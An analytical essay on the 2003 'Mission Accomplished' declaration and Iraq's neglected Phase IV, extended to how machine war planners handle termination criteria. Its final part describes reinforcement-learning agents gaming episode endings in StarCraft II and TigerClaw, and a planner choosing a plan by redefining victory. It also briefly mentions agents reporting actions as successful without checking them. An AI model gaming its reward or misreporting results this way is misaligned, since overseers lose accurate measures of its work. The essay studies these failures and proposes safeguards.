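There is a good case that Phase III was over. Major combat lasted about three weeks. In PBS NewsHour's *Major Combat Operations Over in Iraq* (2003), published on 14 April, Major General Stanley McChrystal says he expects no more major engagements because Iraq's large units have stopped acting coherently. Two days later, Scoop (2003) quoted Franks calling the current phase "decisive combat", or phase three, and leaving it to the president to decide when the war was over. American troops didn't capture Saddam until December, but by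 1 May he no longer controlled a government or an army, which arguably met the objective of sidelining him.

The banner was also right only if Phase IV was a separate mission rather than the rest of the same one. The Congressional Research Service says the operation's focus shifted over time from removing the regime to a more open-ended effort to improve security, government and the economy. On that description, the United States finished one mission and took on another. But Franks had listed a stable, representative government among the objectives in his first briefing to Bush, 15 months before the invasion. The plan also included a search for weapons of mass destruction, the main public reason for the war. The termination criteria, or conditions for ending operations altogether, therefore belonged to Phase IV, and almost none of them had been met when Bush spoke.

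### How much attention each phase received

RAND found that Phase IV was always a low priority at Central Command, Franks's headquarters. Franks writes in his memoirs that he told officials in Washington to look after "the day after" while he looked after "the day of". Rumsfeld had at first presumed that another department, probably State, would govern Iraq.

According to *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), most of Central Command's staff worked on the first three phases, while two majors who had served in Bosnia and Kosovo took charge of the fourth. One of the command's key planners told SIGIR that "there wasn't a whole lot of intellectual energy" going into Phase IV.

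Officials did plan for the aftermath, and RAND explicitly rejects the explanation that they didn't. They prepared in detail for a humanitarian emergency that didn't happen, with refugees and shortages of food and medicine. The headquarters in charge of ground forces wrote a separate plan for the period after combat and revised it 15 times by the middle of March. But its final draft came out on 12 April, when American troops were already in Baghdad. Central Command finished its own detailed reconstruction plan at the end of April, which came with no additional troops or resources.

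Outsiders had also raised the problem. An Army War College study published in February 2003, excerpted by History News Network, pointed out that a country can often achieve its objectives only after the fighting stops.

According to RAND, planners at the ground headquarters tested the invasion plan that same month by playing the enemy's side. Some of them concluded that the campaign would "produce conditions at odds with meeting the strategic objectives". The plan was to break the regime's control of the country as fast as possible, which would win Phase III but leave nobody in control at the start of Phase IV. These planners predicted rising crime, an influx of terrorists and the loss of any dangerous weapons, and recommended deciding in advance which sites to guard.

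Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, left the plan for the attack unchanged because the Iraqi army was the greatest immediate threat to his troops, and he had too few to fight it and secure the country at the same time. He chose to take the risk after the battle rather than during it. He approved the separate plan for the aftermath, but its writers still assumed that Iraqi officials would keep running local services. Their estimate of the troops needed for security also assumed a working police force.

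The Iraqi police and army went home. Widespread looting began as American troops took central Baghdad, more than three weeks before the speech. SIGIR reports that the invasion and the looting cut electricity production from 4,075 megawatts to 711, and that looters caused two-thirds of the damage to the oil industry. Looters also took thousands of tons of munitions, some of which insurgents almost certainly used in roadside bombs. McKiernan refused to order his soldiers to shoot looters, many of whom were women and children.

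More troops might have helped. Peacekeepers in Kosovo started with 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, and RAND calculates that the same ratio in Iraq would have required 526,000 soldiers. Kosovo may be too demanding a standard, because the number needed depends on terrain, resistance and help from local people. But the brigades available in Baghdad could provide about 15,000 soldiers for active security duties in a city of 6.2 million, or 2.4 per 1,000, about an eighth of Kosovo's ratio.

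### Did the declaration change anything?

Most of the important cuts came before the speech, so the speech didn't cause them. This counts against the usual lesson of the banner, that leaders who declare victory too early stop doing what is needed to win.

| Date in 2003 | Decision |
|---|---|
| April | Franks orders much of the invasion force to leave by the end of July, expecting fewer than 30,000 troops to remain |
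| 21 April | Rumsfeld, on Franks's advice, cancels the deployment of 50,000 more troops |
| By 1 May | Central Command has dismantled its forward command centre in Qatar |
| **1 May** | **Bush speaks on the carrier** |
| 6 May | Bush appoints Paul Bremer to run Iraq and tells him to take the time he needs |
| Mid-May | The Pentagon announces that a smaller headquarters will replace McKiernan's |
| 11 July | General John Abizaid, who has just succeeded Franks, halts the withdrawal |

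The dates come from SIGIR. RAND puts the decision to stop reinforcements slightly earlier, when troops entered Baghdad, which only strengthens the point.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with what Franks had told Bush in 2002, that troop numbers would keep growing during Phase IV, perhaps to 250,000, until the coalition had met its objectives. According to RAND, stopping the reinforcements in effect changed the plan, and nobody consulted the planning staffs. Yet senior officials had always intended to have only 30,000 to 40,000 troops in Iraq by the autumn. Both expectations could persist until April because they conflicted only if Phase IV went badly.

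The change of headquarters follows the same pattern. KPBS (2008) reports that Franks ordered McKiernan's team, which included some of the Army's most experienced commanders, to leave Baghdad for Kuwait shortly after the city fell. History News Network's *Occupation Plan for Iraq Faulted in Army History* says the decision reflected an assumption that the major fighting was over. The decision put a short-staffed headquarters led by a newly promoted general in charge, over the objections of the Army's second most senior officer.

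So Franks's judgement that the decisive part of the war was ending probably led both to the cuts and to his request for a public announcement, and the speech itself probably didn't cause the cuts.

Officials had wanted to hand power to Iraqis within months, but five days after the speech, Bush told Bremer to prepare for a longer stay. For about two months, the United States was extending its occupation while its army was still carrying out orders to leave.

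A smaller effect is harder to rule out. A president who has announced the end of major combat may be reluctant to send more troops, and that reluctance could have delayed the reversal. None of the official histories contains evidence that it did, and Abizaid stopped the withdrawal ten weeks after the speech.

The speech hurt the White House's credibility. At the October briefing, a reporter asked McClellan whether that week's suicide attacks in Baghdad counted as major combat. McClellan avoided the question and said that difficulties remained. Reporters also pressed him on whether Bush had wanted Americans to think the war was over. Bush had announced the end of a phase that most viewers had never heard of, so every later attack looked to them like proof that he had been wrong.

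### The first decisions of the occupation

What happened after 1 May also depended on two orders that Bremer issued later that month as head of the Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed occupied Iraq. Both orders remain controversial.

The first order, on 16 May, banned the top four ranks of Saddam's Ba'ath Party from public jobs. American intelligence agencies estimated that this would affect about 20,000 people. The order also dismissed any full party member from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities, hospitals and state companies. Many Shia and Kurdish Iraqis considered a strict ban essential to keep the party from returning to power. But Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who led the new military headquarters, said the order removed nearly everyone with the experience to run the country.

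A week later, the second order dissolved the armed forces and several security agencies, putting about 500,000 men out of work. Central Command had planned to use Iraqi soldiers to keep order, and American commanders had begun to reassemble some units. Walter Slocombe, the adviser who drafted the order, argued that the army had already dissolved itself and that Kurdish and Shia leaders would have objected to bringing it back. General David Petraeus, then commanding a division in northern Iraq, believed the order created tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of additional enemies. After former soldiers rioted, Bremer agreed to pay them.

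In the Army's own history, *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (2019), Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues agree with the critics that the two orders made the situation far worse. They describe the invasion as an operational success that the military could not turn into a strategic victory.

If the orders did as much harm as Rayburn and colleagues think, some of the later violence could still have been avoided on 1 May, and it would be unfair to treat it all as evidence that Bush should have seen the war was far from over. But the risk was already visible. Jay Garner, who led the first reconstruction team, remembers Abizaid telling him in the first week of April that there would be a guerrilla war.

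American leaders kept making a similar mistake for years afterwards. According to Rayburn and colleagues, commanders from 2005 onwards treated elections as a sign that support for the insurgency would fade. They carefully managed base closures and troop withdrawals, and handed responsibility to Iraqi forces that most Sunnis regarded as illegitimate. This hastened the civil war. Even after a bombing at a mosque in Samarra in February 2006 made the civil war obvious to them, they kept to the handover plan.

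### Deaths before and after

SIGIR counts 139 American troops killed in the invasion phase. By the fifth anniversary of the speech, The Philadelphia Inquirer counted at least 4,061 deaths, more than 3,900 of them after that phase. The Pentagon's total for the whole operation, which formally ended in August 2010, is about 4,400.

The invasion was nevertheless more dangerous per day. It killed about 3.3 American troops a day over six weeks, compared with about 2.1 a day over the following five years. Phase IV killed far more people in total because it lasted much longer. In May 2003, anyone judging the war by its daily losses could reasonably have thought the worst was over.

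Iraqi deaths are much less certain. SIGIR gives a figure of 7,413 civilians for the invasion. Three well-known estimates cover roughly the period from the invasion to the middle of 2006:

| Source | Method | Violent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Civilian deaths found in press reports and other records | About 48,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | Interviews with 9,345 households | 151,000 |
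| Survey published in *The Lancet* in 2006 | Interviews with 1,849 households | 601,000 |

Iraq Body Count misses deaths that nobody reported, so its figure is probably too low. The two surveys include fighters as well as civilians, and estimate the national total from a sample. The *Lancet* survey visited only 47 places and the other nearly 1,000, so a few unusually violent neighbourhoods could have skewed the *Lancet* result much more. I trust the larger survey more, although people may have been afraid to tell its government interviewers about some deaths. Even by the lowest count, more than four-fifths of the deaths came after the invasion phase.

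### Other declarations of victory

The 1991 war against Iraq ended with a more limited claim. A US-led coalition began its ground attack on 24 February, and President George H. W. Bush, George W. Bush's father, halted it after 100 hours. Iraq's army had left Kuwait, so the coalition had achieved the objective the United Nations authorised.

The ending still left much unresolved. Saddam stayed in power. In the ceasefire talks, American commanders let Iraq keep flying helicopters, which Saddam's forces used to crush Shia and Kurdish uprisings. The United States and its allies then patrolled Iraqi airspace for 12 years. Rayburn and colleagues note that "interwar" is a doubtful name for this period because low-level conflict never stopped.

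The aftermath went better in Kuwait, where American and Kuwaiti officials had planned the reconstruction before the liberation. SIGIR reports that the country recovered quickly. But planners seem to have learned more from the fighting than from the reconstruction. According to the Army's history, quoted in Task & Purpose's *The Hubris Of The Pentagon’s Disastrous Invasion Of Iraq, In One Paragraph*, defence thinkers concluded from the 1991 war that technology would let the United States defeat any enemy, which encouraged them to believe a smaller army would be enough.

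A declaration can also come with an immediate change of policy. In December 2018, President Donald Trump announced that the United States had defeated Islamic State in Syria, and ordered about 2,000 American troops to leave. The group still held some territory, which it lost the following March. Trump's defence secretary, Jim Mattis, resigned over the decision, and Trump later agreed to keep some troops there. This fits the usual lesson about "Mission Accomplished" better than Iraq does, because Trump gave victory as his reason for withdrawing.

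In June 2025, within hours of American air strikes on Iran's main uranium enrichment sites, Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". Nobody could have inspected the damage by then, and some of it was deep underground. The customer-service agents did something similar when they reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The assessments that followed varied widely. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which leaked within days, suggested that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. The CIA director said that key sites would take years to rebuild, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. All three agreed that the strikes had done real damage.

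Destroying the sites was also only part of the job. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. At the end of 2025, international inspectors still could not verify where it was.

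## What a machine planner would do with a war that ends at victory in battle

If a computer program compares war plans by the losses each would cause, someone has to tell it when to stop counting, and that choice can decide which plan it recommends. No publicly known program plans whole wars. Existing software helps plan battles and choose targets, so predictions about how a machine would plan a whole war rest partly on inference.

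### Who decides that a war is over

American forces share a body of guidance called joint doctrine. Its planning manual is Joint Publication 5-0, and the latest public edition dates from December 2020. Two of its terms describe how operations end:

- The *military end state* is the set of conditions that together amount to achieving every military objective.
- *Termination criteria* are the standards an operation must meet before it can end. The president or the defence secretary approves them.

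The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, the official website for these manuals, describes doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as paramount. Only people with a military access card can see its full list of manuals, so there may be a newer edition of 5-0 that is not listed publicly.

Termination criteria mark the end of an operation roughly as the episode boundary marks the end of a learning agent's episode, but judging whether an operation has met them takes more work. A commander's staff checks whether the force has done what it set out to do, such as destroying a tank battalion, and whether this changed the situation, for example by leaving the enemy unable to attack. The commander reports the results upwards and the president decides. The people measuring success therefore work for the people who set the criteria, and both gain from a finding of success.

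The military end state can also come before the country has achieved its aims, because it normally marks the point where armed force stops being the main way to pursue them. This makes sense, since soldiers aren't the best people to rebuild courts or power stations. But it also lets a commander finish the military's part when nobody is ready to take over, as happened in Iraq in 2003.

The American strategist Fred Iklé explained in *Every War Must End* (1971) that this happens so often because governments plan their opening campaigns in detail but give little thought to how the fighting will produce an acceptable peace. His examples include Japan, which prepared the attack on Pearl Harbor carefully but had only a vague idea of how to end a war with the United States. Britain and France likewise planned carefully to limit their losses at Suez in 1956, but had no good plan for what would follow.

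Iklé was equally concerned about wars that go on too long. Leaders who want to end a losing war may face accusations of treason from their own side, so continuing can be safer for them than stopping. A rule that only prevents early declarations of victory would make this problem worse.

### How a simulated battle ends

Combat simulations need a much simpler ending. *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced a version of the strategy game for training agents. One scoring method gives an agent 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and -1 for a loss at the end of the game. The other keeps a running score that rises as the agent mines resources and falls as it loses units or buildings, but this score only partly reflects who is winning.

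Military versions of the game use similar endings. In one scenario in *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a scouting aircraft guides ten ground units to a single enemy unit, and they win if they destroy it before time runs out.

The US Army Research Laboratory built a more elaborate battle called TigerClaw inside StarCraft II. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, describe how a Blue force must cross a dry riverbed, defeat a Red force and take control of certain places. The agent commanding Blue receives these rewards:

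| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Blue crosses the riverbed | +10 |
| Blue retreats back across it | -10 |
| Blue destroys a Red unit | +10 |
| Blue loses a unit | -10 |

Losing one unit to destroy two therefore gains 10 points. Goecks and colleagues worry that trained agents will sacrifice units whenever this raises the final score, even when a human commander would find the sacrifice unacceptable. They penalise losses for this reason, but say the penalty is hard to balance against the other goals.

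*Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the study, describes the Red force as occupying a neutral city. The paper lists no rewards relating to the city's inhabitants or to keeping order there after the battle. That is reasonable for an experiment in tactics, but even an agent with a perfect score has learned nothing about occupation.

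Waytowich and colleagues tested whether one human demonstration could help an agent learn. They first let the agent take over near the end of the demonstrated battle, then moved its starting point earlier as it improved. Each agent trained for about 112,000 battles. The last column below is the difference in losses multiplied by 10, which gives the average score from destroyed units alone.

| Commander | Blue units lost | Red units destroyed | Points from units |
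|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142 |
| Agent taught from the demonstration, with a map image | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102 |
| Agent taught from the demonstration, without the image | 10.66 | 13.08 | 24 |
| Ordinary training, with a map image | 13.57 | 15.02 | 15 |
| Ordinary training, without the image | 11.22 | 12.33 | 11 |

The best agent protected its own units about as well as the human but destroyed fewer of the enemy's. The agent given ordinary training with the image destroyed more enemy units than either taught agent, but it lost almost one Blue unit for every Red unit it destroyed. Using this method to train an agent for a whole war would also require someone to demonstrate a good occupation, and the demonstration used here ends with the battle.

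Goecks and colleagues also ran TigerClaw in OpSim, a military planning simulator. The mission lasts about eight hours in real time, judging by the 240 hours that thirty runs would take. The OpSim agent gains 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and loses 1 when a friendly unit is destroyed. Damage to a unit counts for half as much. At every step, the agent also loses 0.01 points for each kilometre between it and its goal.

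Ten kilometres from the goal, ten steps therefore carried the same penalty as losing a unit. If losing a unit also ended that unit's distance penalty, a slow advance could be penalized more than destruction, much as the wolf was penalized more for delay than for hitting a rock. Goecks and colleagues don't say whether the distance penalty ended when a unit was lost, and the trained agent showed no sign of losing units on purpose. It lost an average of 0.4 units, compared with about 4 for a commander following rules written by military experts. It did this by sending only tanks and fighting infantry into battle and keeping weaker units away from the enemy.

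### What agents have done in war simulators

There are few documented cases of agents manipulating the end of a simulated battle. The clearest comes from the original StarCraft II experiments. They used the ordinary game, in which a player loses when all their buildings are destroyed, and the researchers declared a tie after 30 minutes. None of the agents rewarded only for the final result learned to play well. The most successful used one faction's ability to lift its buildings into the air, and avoided constant defeat by moving them out of range. The weakest computer opponent then struggled to win before time ran out.

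This is very close to playfun's pause in Tetris, though lifting off is a legal move that human players also use.

Dharna and colleagues describe another kind of escape. Agents in StarCraft II combat left the area where they could control their units, and the game's built-in AI then fought for them. This changed who was in command, but the battle continued.

In early TigerClaw experiments, the agent found a different exploit, driving armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. Goecks and colleagues say researchers often miss such tricks during training and find them only by studying what the finished agent does. They consider this useful for finding faults in simulators. But if researchers often miss such tricks, the lack of reported stalling is weak evidence that agents don't stall.

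Agents often flee in air-combat research, but mostly because they are instructed to. The 2025 paper *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes agents whose task was to survive for up to 300 steps against skilled opponents. They escaped in more than half of encounters with up to three aircraft on each side. An escape meant that no fleeing aircraft was killed, and leaving the combat area also counted. The escape rate therefore doesn't distinguish an aircraft that outmanoeuvred its pursuer from one that left the area.

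Designers sometimes close a loophole in advance. The reward function in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives credit for destroying an opponent with a missile but not for ramming it. It also continually penalizes the agent for being far from the opponent and for aiming away from it. If crashing ended the episode with a small enough penalty, it could become the better option for an agent that flies poorly. Withholding reward for ramming shows that the designers had considered one bad ending, but it isn't evidence that an agent tried it.

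The best-known story about a military agent isn't evidence either. In 2023, a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that killed its operator for stopping it from attacking, but later said this was a thought experiment and that nobody had run such a simulation.

### What language-model planners are for

Language models have brought planning software closer to how officers work, because an officer can describe a mission in ordinary words. *COA-GPT* (2024) describes a system that drafts *courses of action*, the outline plans that a staff compares before choosing one. Its developers tested it in TigerClaw, where the plan could change but the mission ended with the battle. The mission was to attack across the riverbed, seize a place called Objective Lion and eliminate the enemy.

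Thunderforge, a newer Pentagon project, has put planning agents into the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Scale AI, which works on the project, advertises a 36% cut in planning time in its marketing piece *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes another tool built for speed and reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

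*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

These public descriptions focus on how quickly the tools produce plans or targets. They don't cover how the tools rank a quick victory against a stable peace, or whether they rank outcomes at all. Speed might help with the aftermath if staffs used the time saved to test more ways an occupation could go wrong. But faster targeting mainly helps with the fighting, which armies already plan best.

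A language model also may not have been trained on thousands of simulated wars, so it may not have learned to exploit how they end. The risk comes instead from how the request is worded. If an officer asks for the plan that reaches the military end state with the fewest losses, a model that follows the request literally will ignore losses after that point.

### Three plans for the same war

In this invented example, a government wants to remove a hostile regime and uses a planning program to predict how many of its own soldiers will die under each of two plans. Plan A is a fast attack by a force too small to keep order afterwards. Plan B uses a larger force that advances more slowly and secures towns and weapons depots on the way.

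| Plan | Deaths before the regime falls | Deaths afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 4,000 | 4,150 |
| B | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

If the program stops counting when the regime falls, it picks Plan A, which saves 150 lives during the invasion but leads to 3,000 more deaths afterwards. The program ignores what follows a fixed boundary, like the agent that jumps into a trap on the last step, but it hasn't manipulated anything.

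Suppose the war ends when the enemy's army is defeated, and someone lets the program count dispersed units as defeated. This makes a new plan attractive, Plan C, which scatters the enemy's soldiers as fast as possible and lets them go home with their weapons. It reaches "victory" after 90 deaths, but many of the scattered soldiers then return as guerrillas, and another 5,000 of the government's own soldiers die.

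Plan C has the best score but the worst total, 5,090. This time the program ends the episode sooner by choosing a plan that meets the definition of victory without making the enemy less dangerous.

Requiring enemy soldiers to surrender their weapons would rule out Plan C, but the program would then go back to Plan A. Counting all the later deaths corrects both errors, because a death then counts the same whether it happens before or after "victory", and the program gains nothing by declaring victory sooner.

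The program doesn't have to give later deaths much weight to choose correctly. If each one counts for a fraction $w$ of a death during the invasion, Plan B beats Plan A when

$$300 + 1{,}000w < 150 + 4{,}000w, \quad\text{that is, when } w > 0.05.$$

With Plan C available, the threshold rises only to 0.0525, but ordinary discounting could easily push the weight on later deaths below this. Suppose the program works in one-hour steps with a discount factor of 0.99, a common value. The weight falls below 5% after about 300 hours, or less than 13 days. For deaths a year later to keep a weight of 5%, the discount factor would have to be about 0.9997. A program could therefore use bootstrapping to count what happens after the regime falls and still choose almost as if the war ended there.

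The discount factor can affect tactics too. Goecks and colleagues cite research on small simulated battles in which changing the discount factor altered which principles of war, such as concentrating forces, the agents followed.

The point at which the program stops counting deaths also affects whether a war looks worth starting. Suppose the government would accept up to 500 deaths to remove the regime. Plan A seems acceptable if the count stops at victory, after 150 deaths, but neither plan is acceptable if the program counts every death. The program must also be given this limit, or some other measure of how much removing the regime is worth. If it only minimises deaths among the government's own soldiers, it will always recommend against going to war.

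These figures make Plan B an easy choice, because it would lead to fewer total deaths than Plan A unless its later deaths reached 3,850. Real forecasts of an occupation are much less certain, and a commander who knows that a slower attack will take 150 lives may reasonably distrust a prediction that it will save thousands later. The example also leaves out enemy soldiers and civilians, who may die in far larger numbers than the government's own troops.

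People have moved a boundary like this without a machine's help. In 1967, American commanders in Vietnam were trying to show that they were wearing down the enemy. They kept their estimate of enemy strength below 300,000 by removing part-time village militias from it. Their reason was that the militias were poorly armed and mostly stayed near home. But CIA analysts thought the militias caused many American casualties, and they put total enemy strength much higher.

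### Where the comparison breaks down

Voters, rivals and courts can hold political leaders responsible for what happens after they declare victory, which gives leaders a reason to care about the aftermath. The program choosing Plan A has no such reason, because a learning agent's score is final when the episode ends.

That reason can be weak, though. A leader who faces an election before the worst losses arrive may prefer Plan A too. Accountability can also prolong a war. A leader who expects to lose power after any defeat has little more to lose personally by fighting on, even with a small chance of success, while people continue to die. Political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*. It resembles the StarCraft agent moving its buildings out of reach to delay defeat.

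Leaders also can't replay a war, whereas the TigerClaw agents fought over 100,000 battles, enough to find a loophole by chance and learn to repeat it. Trial and error therefore can't explain a leader's premature declaration of victory in the same way. Mistaken assumptions, pressure and wishful thinking are more likely causes. A machine planner could practise in a simulator and then apply what it had learned to a war that is fought only once.

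The simulated opponent is another difference. In TigerClaw, Red either follows a script or attacks all-out under the control of the game's AI. Red can't hide among civilians, wait for Blue to leave or negotiate. Training against such an enemy would not teach a planner that a scattered army can return.

Real opponents help decide when a war ends. After one side declares victory, the other can keep fighting, as the 2026 war with Iran demonstrated, just as a Go player can keep playing after the opponent passes.

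The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 American law, generally gives a president 60 days to fight without approval from Congress. On 1 May, as the deadline arrived, Trump told Congress that it didn't apply because hostilities had "terminated". PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reports that he made clear in the same letter that the war might be far from over. CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* reports that he notified Congress in July that military action had resumed after a months-long ceasefire.

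According to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026), hostilities restarted on 7 July and the notice opened a new 60-day window. Trump accused Iran of attacking commercial ships in violation of a 17 June memorandum. Congress had passed resolutions to end American involvement, and Trump said these resolutions helped Iran.

The legal clock on the war could be reset even though the war itself could not. President Trump avoided one deadline by declaring hostilities over, and started another by resuming them. This resembles an agent ending an episode to escape a penalty, but the ceasefire was real, Iran's actions also mattered, and the public facts don't establish that Trump declared an end in order to restart the clock. The case still shows that a time limit is weak if the person it restrains can decide when it stops running.

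### Safeguards and their costs

One safeguard is to have someone outside the chain of command judge whether a force has met its termination criteria. This would matter even more with a machine planner, which shouldn't grade its own plan any more than a coding agent should grade its own program. The outside judge would need independent information, because a judge who sees only the commander's figures may repeat the commander's mistakes.

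An independent assessor may not prevail. In the Vietnam dispute, the CIA's leaders gave way and accepted an estimate close to the military's figures, about two months before the Tet Offensive in January 1968. Assessors can also err by waiting too long. If they get blamed for approving an end too early but not for delaying one, they have a reason to keep saying that the war isn't over. Every extra month of checking also costs money, and more people may die in that time.

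Settling the definitions before the war begins would be easier. If "defeated" means that a unit has surrendered its weapons, neither a commander nor a program should be able to change this later without telling whoever approved it. This would reduce flexibility somewhat. A definition written for an army with tanks may not suit an enemy that turns to guerrilla warfare, so leaders need a way to revise it openly.

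Longer horizons deal with Plan A directly, but they require a model of the occupation. The Pentagon has tried to build such models. In the late 2000s, its research agency DARPA ran a programme called COMPOEX, which linked simulations of political, economic and social effects to help leaders plan large campaigns. Goecks and colleagues write that COMPOEX and similar projects need a rigid description of the problem, so adding a new kind of weapon or tactic takes a lot of expensive manual work.

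Learning from simulated experience avoids some of that work but takes much more computing. Goecks and colleagues could run 12,800 StarCraft battles a day on 35 processors, and their agents needed about five days of training at that rate. If each battle represents eight hours and researchers add a year of occupation in the same detail, each run becomes about 1,100 times as long, and the same training would take around 15 years. Coarser steps or more processors would shorten this, but a less detailed simulation may omit whatever causes an insurgency.

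A fast simulation might still be wrong about people. An agent can check its predictions about a battle against thousands of other simulated battles, but the simulator itself can only be checked against real occupations, and there are few of them. A sensible compromise is to have the program report deaths before and after "victory" separately, with a range for each. Officials can then see that Plan A looks best only because the count stopped, and decide how much they trust the longer forecast.

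The most serious danger of strict criteria and long horizons is a war that never ends. A condition such as a stable, representative government may be out of reach however long the troops stay. Suppose staying costs 100 soldiers' lives a year indefinitely, and the planner discounts each year by a factor of 0.95. The formula for an endless task gives a total cost of

$$\frac{100}{1-0.95} = 2{,}000.$$

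If leaving now would lead to the equivalent of 1,500 deaths, leaving is the better choice, although the war has failed by its own criteria. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying would lead to the equivalent of only 1,000 deaths, so the planner should stay. Under a rule that allows troops to leave only after success, the planner never makes this comparison. Termination criteria therefore need conditions for stopping without success, even though leaders will find these embarrassing to write and an enemy that learns of them may hold out until they apply.

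Leaders can also make a declaration easier to reverse. They could announce that major combat has ended but keep enough troops nearby to resume fighting until an agreed period has passed without serious attacks. A false declaration would then do less damage. In Iraq, Franks had ordered much of the invasion force to leave before anyone knew whether the country was secure.

The drawback is that troops stay away from home, and allies may doubt that the war is really over. An enemy can also wait out a fixed period and attack the day after it expires. And as the Iran case shows, a president can use a reversible declaration to restart a legal clock. Counting the days of fighting before and after a ceasefire together would close that loophole, but a president close to the limit might then be slower to defend troops when the other side breaks the truce.

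The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Periods of War* (2010) explains that the president or Congress sets the official end of a U.S. war, and that later laws have sometimes extended the dates so that more veterans qualify for benefits. President Harry Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities in the Second World War on the last day of 1946, about 16 months after Japan's surrender. Officials can therefore keep one date for the end of combat, another for legal powers and a third for veterans' benefits. A planning program could do the same, as long as it doesn't stop counting deaths on any of these dates.
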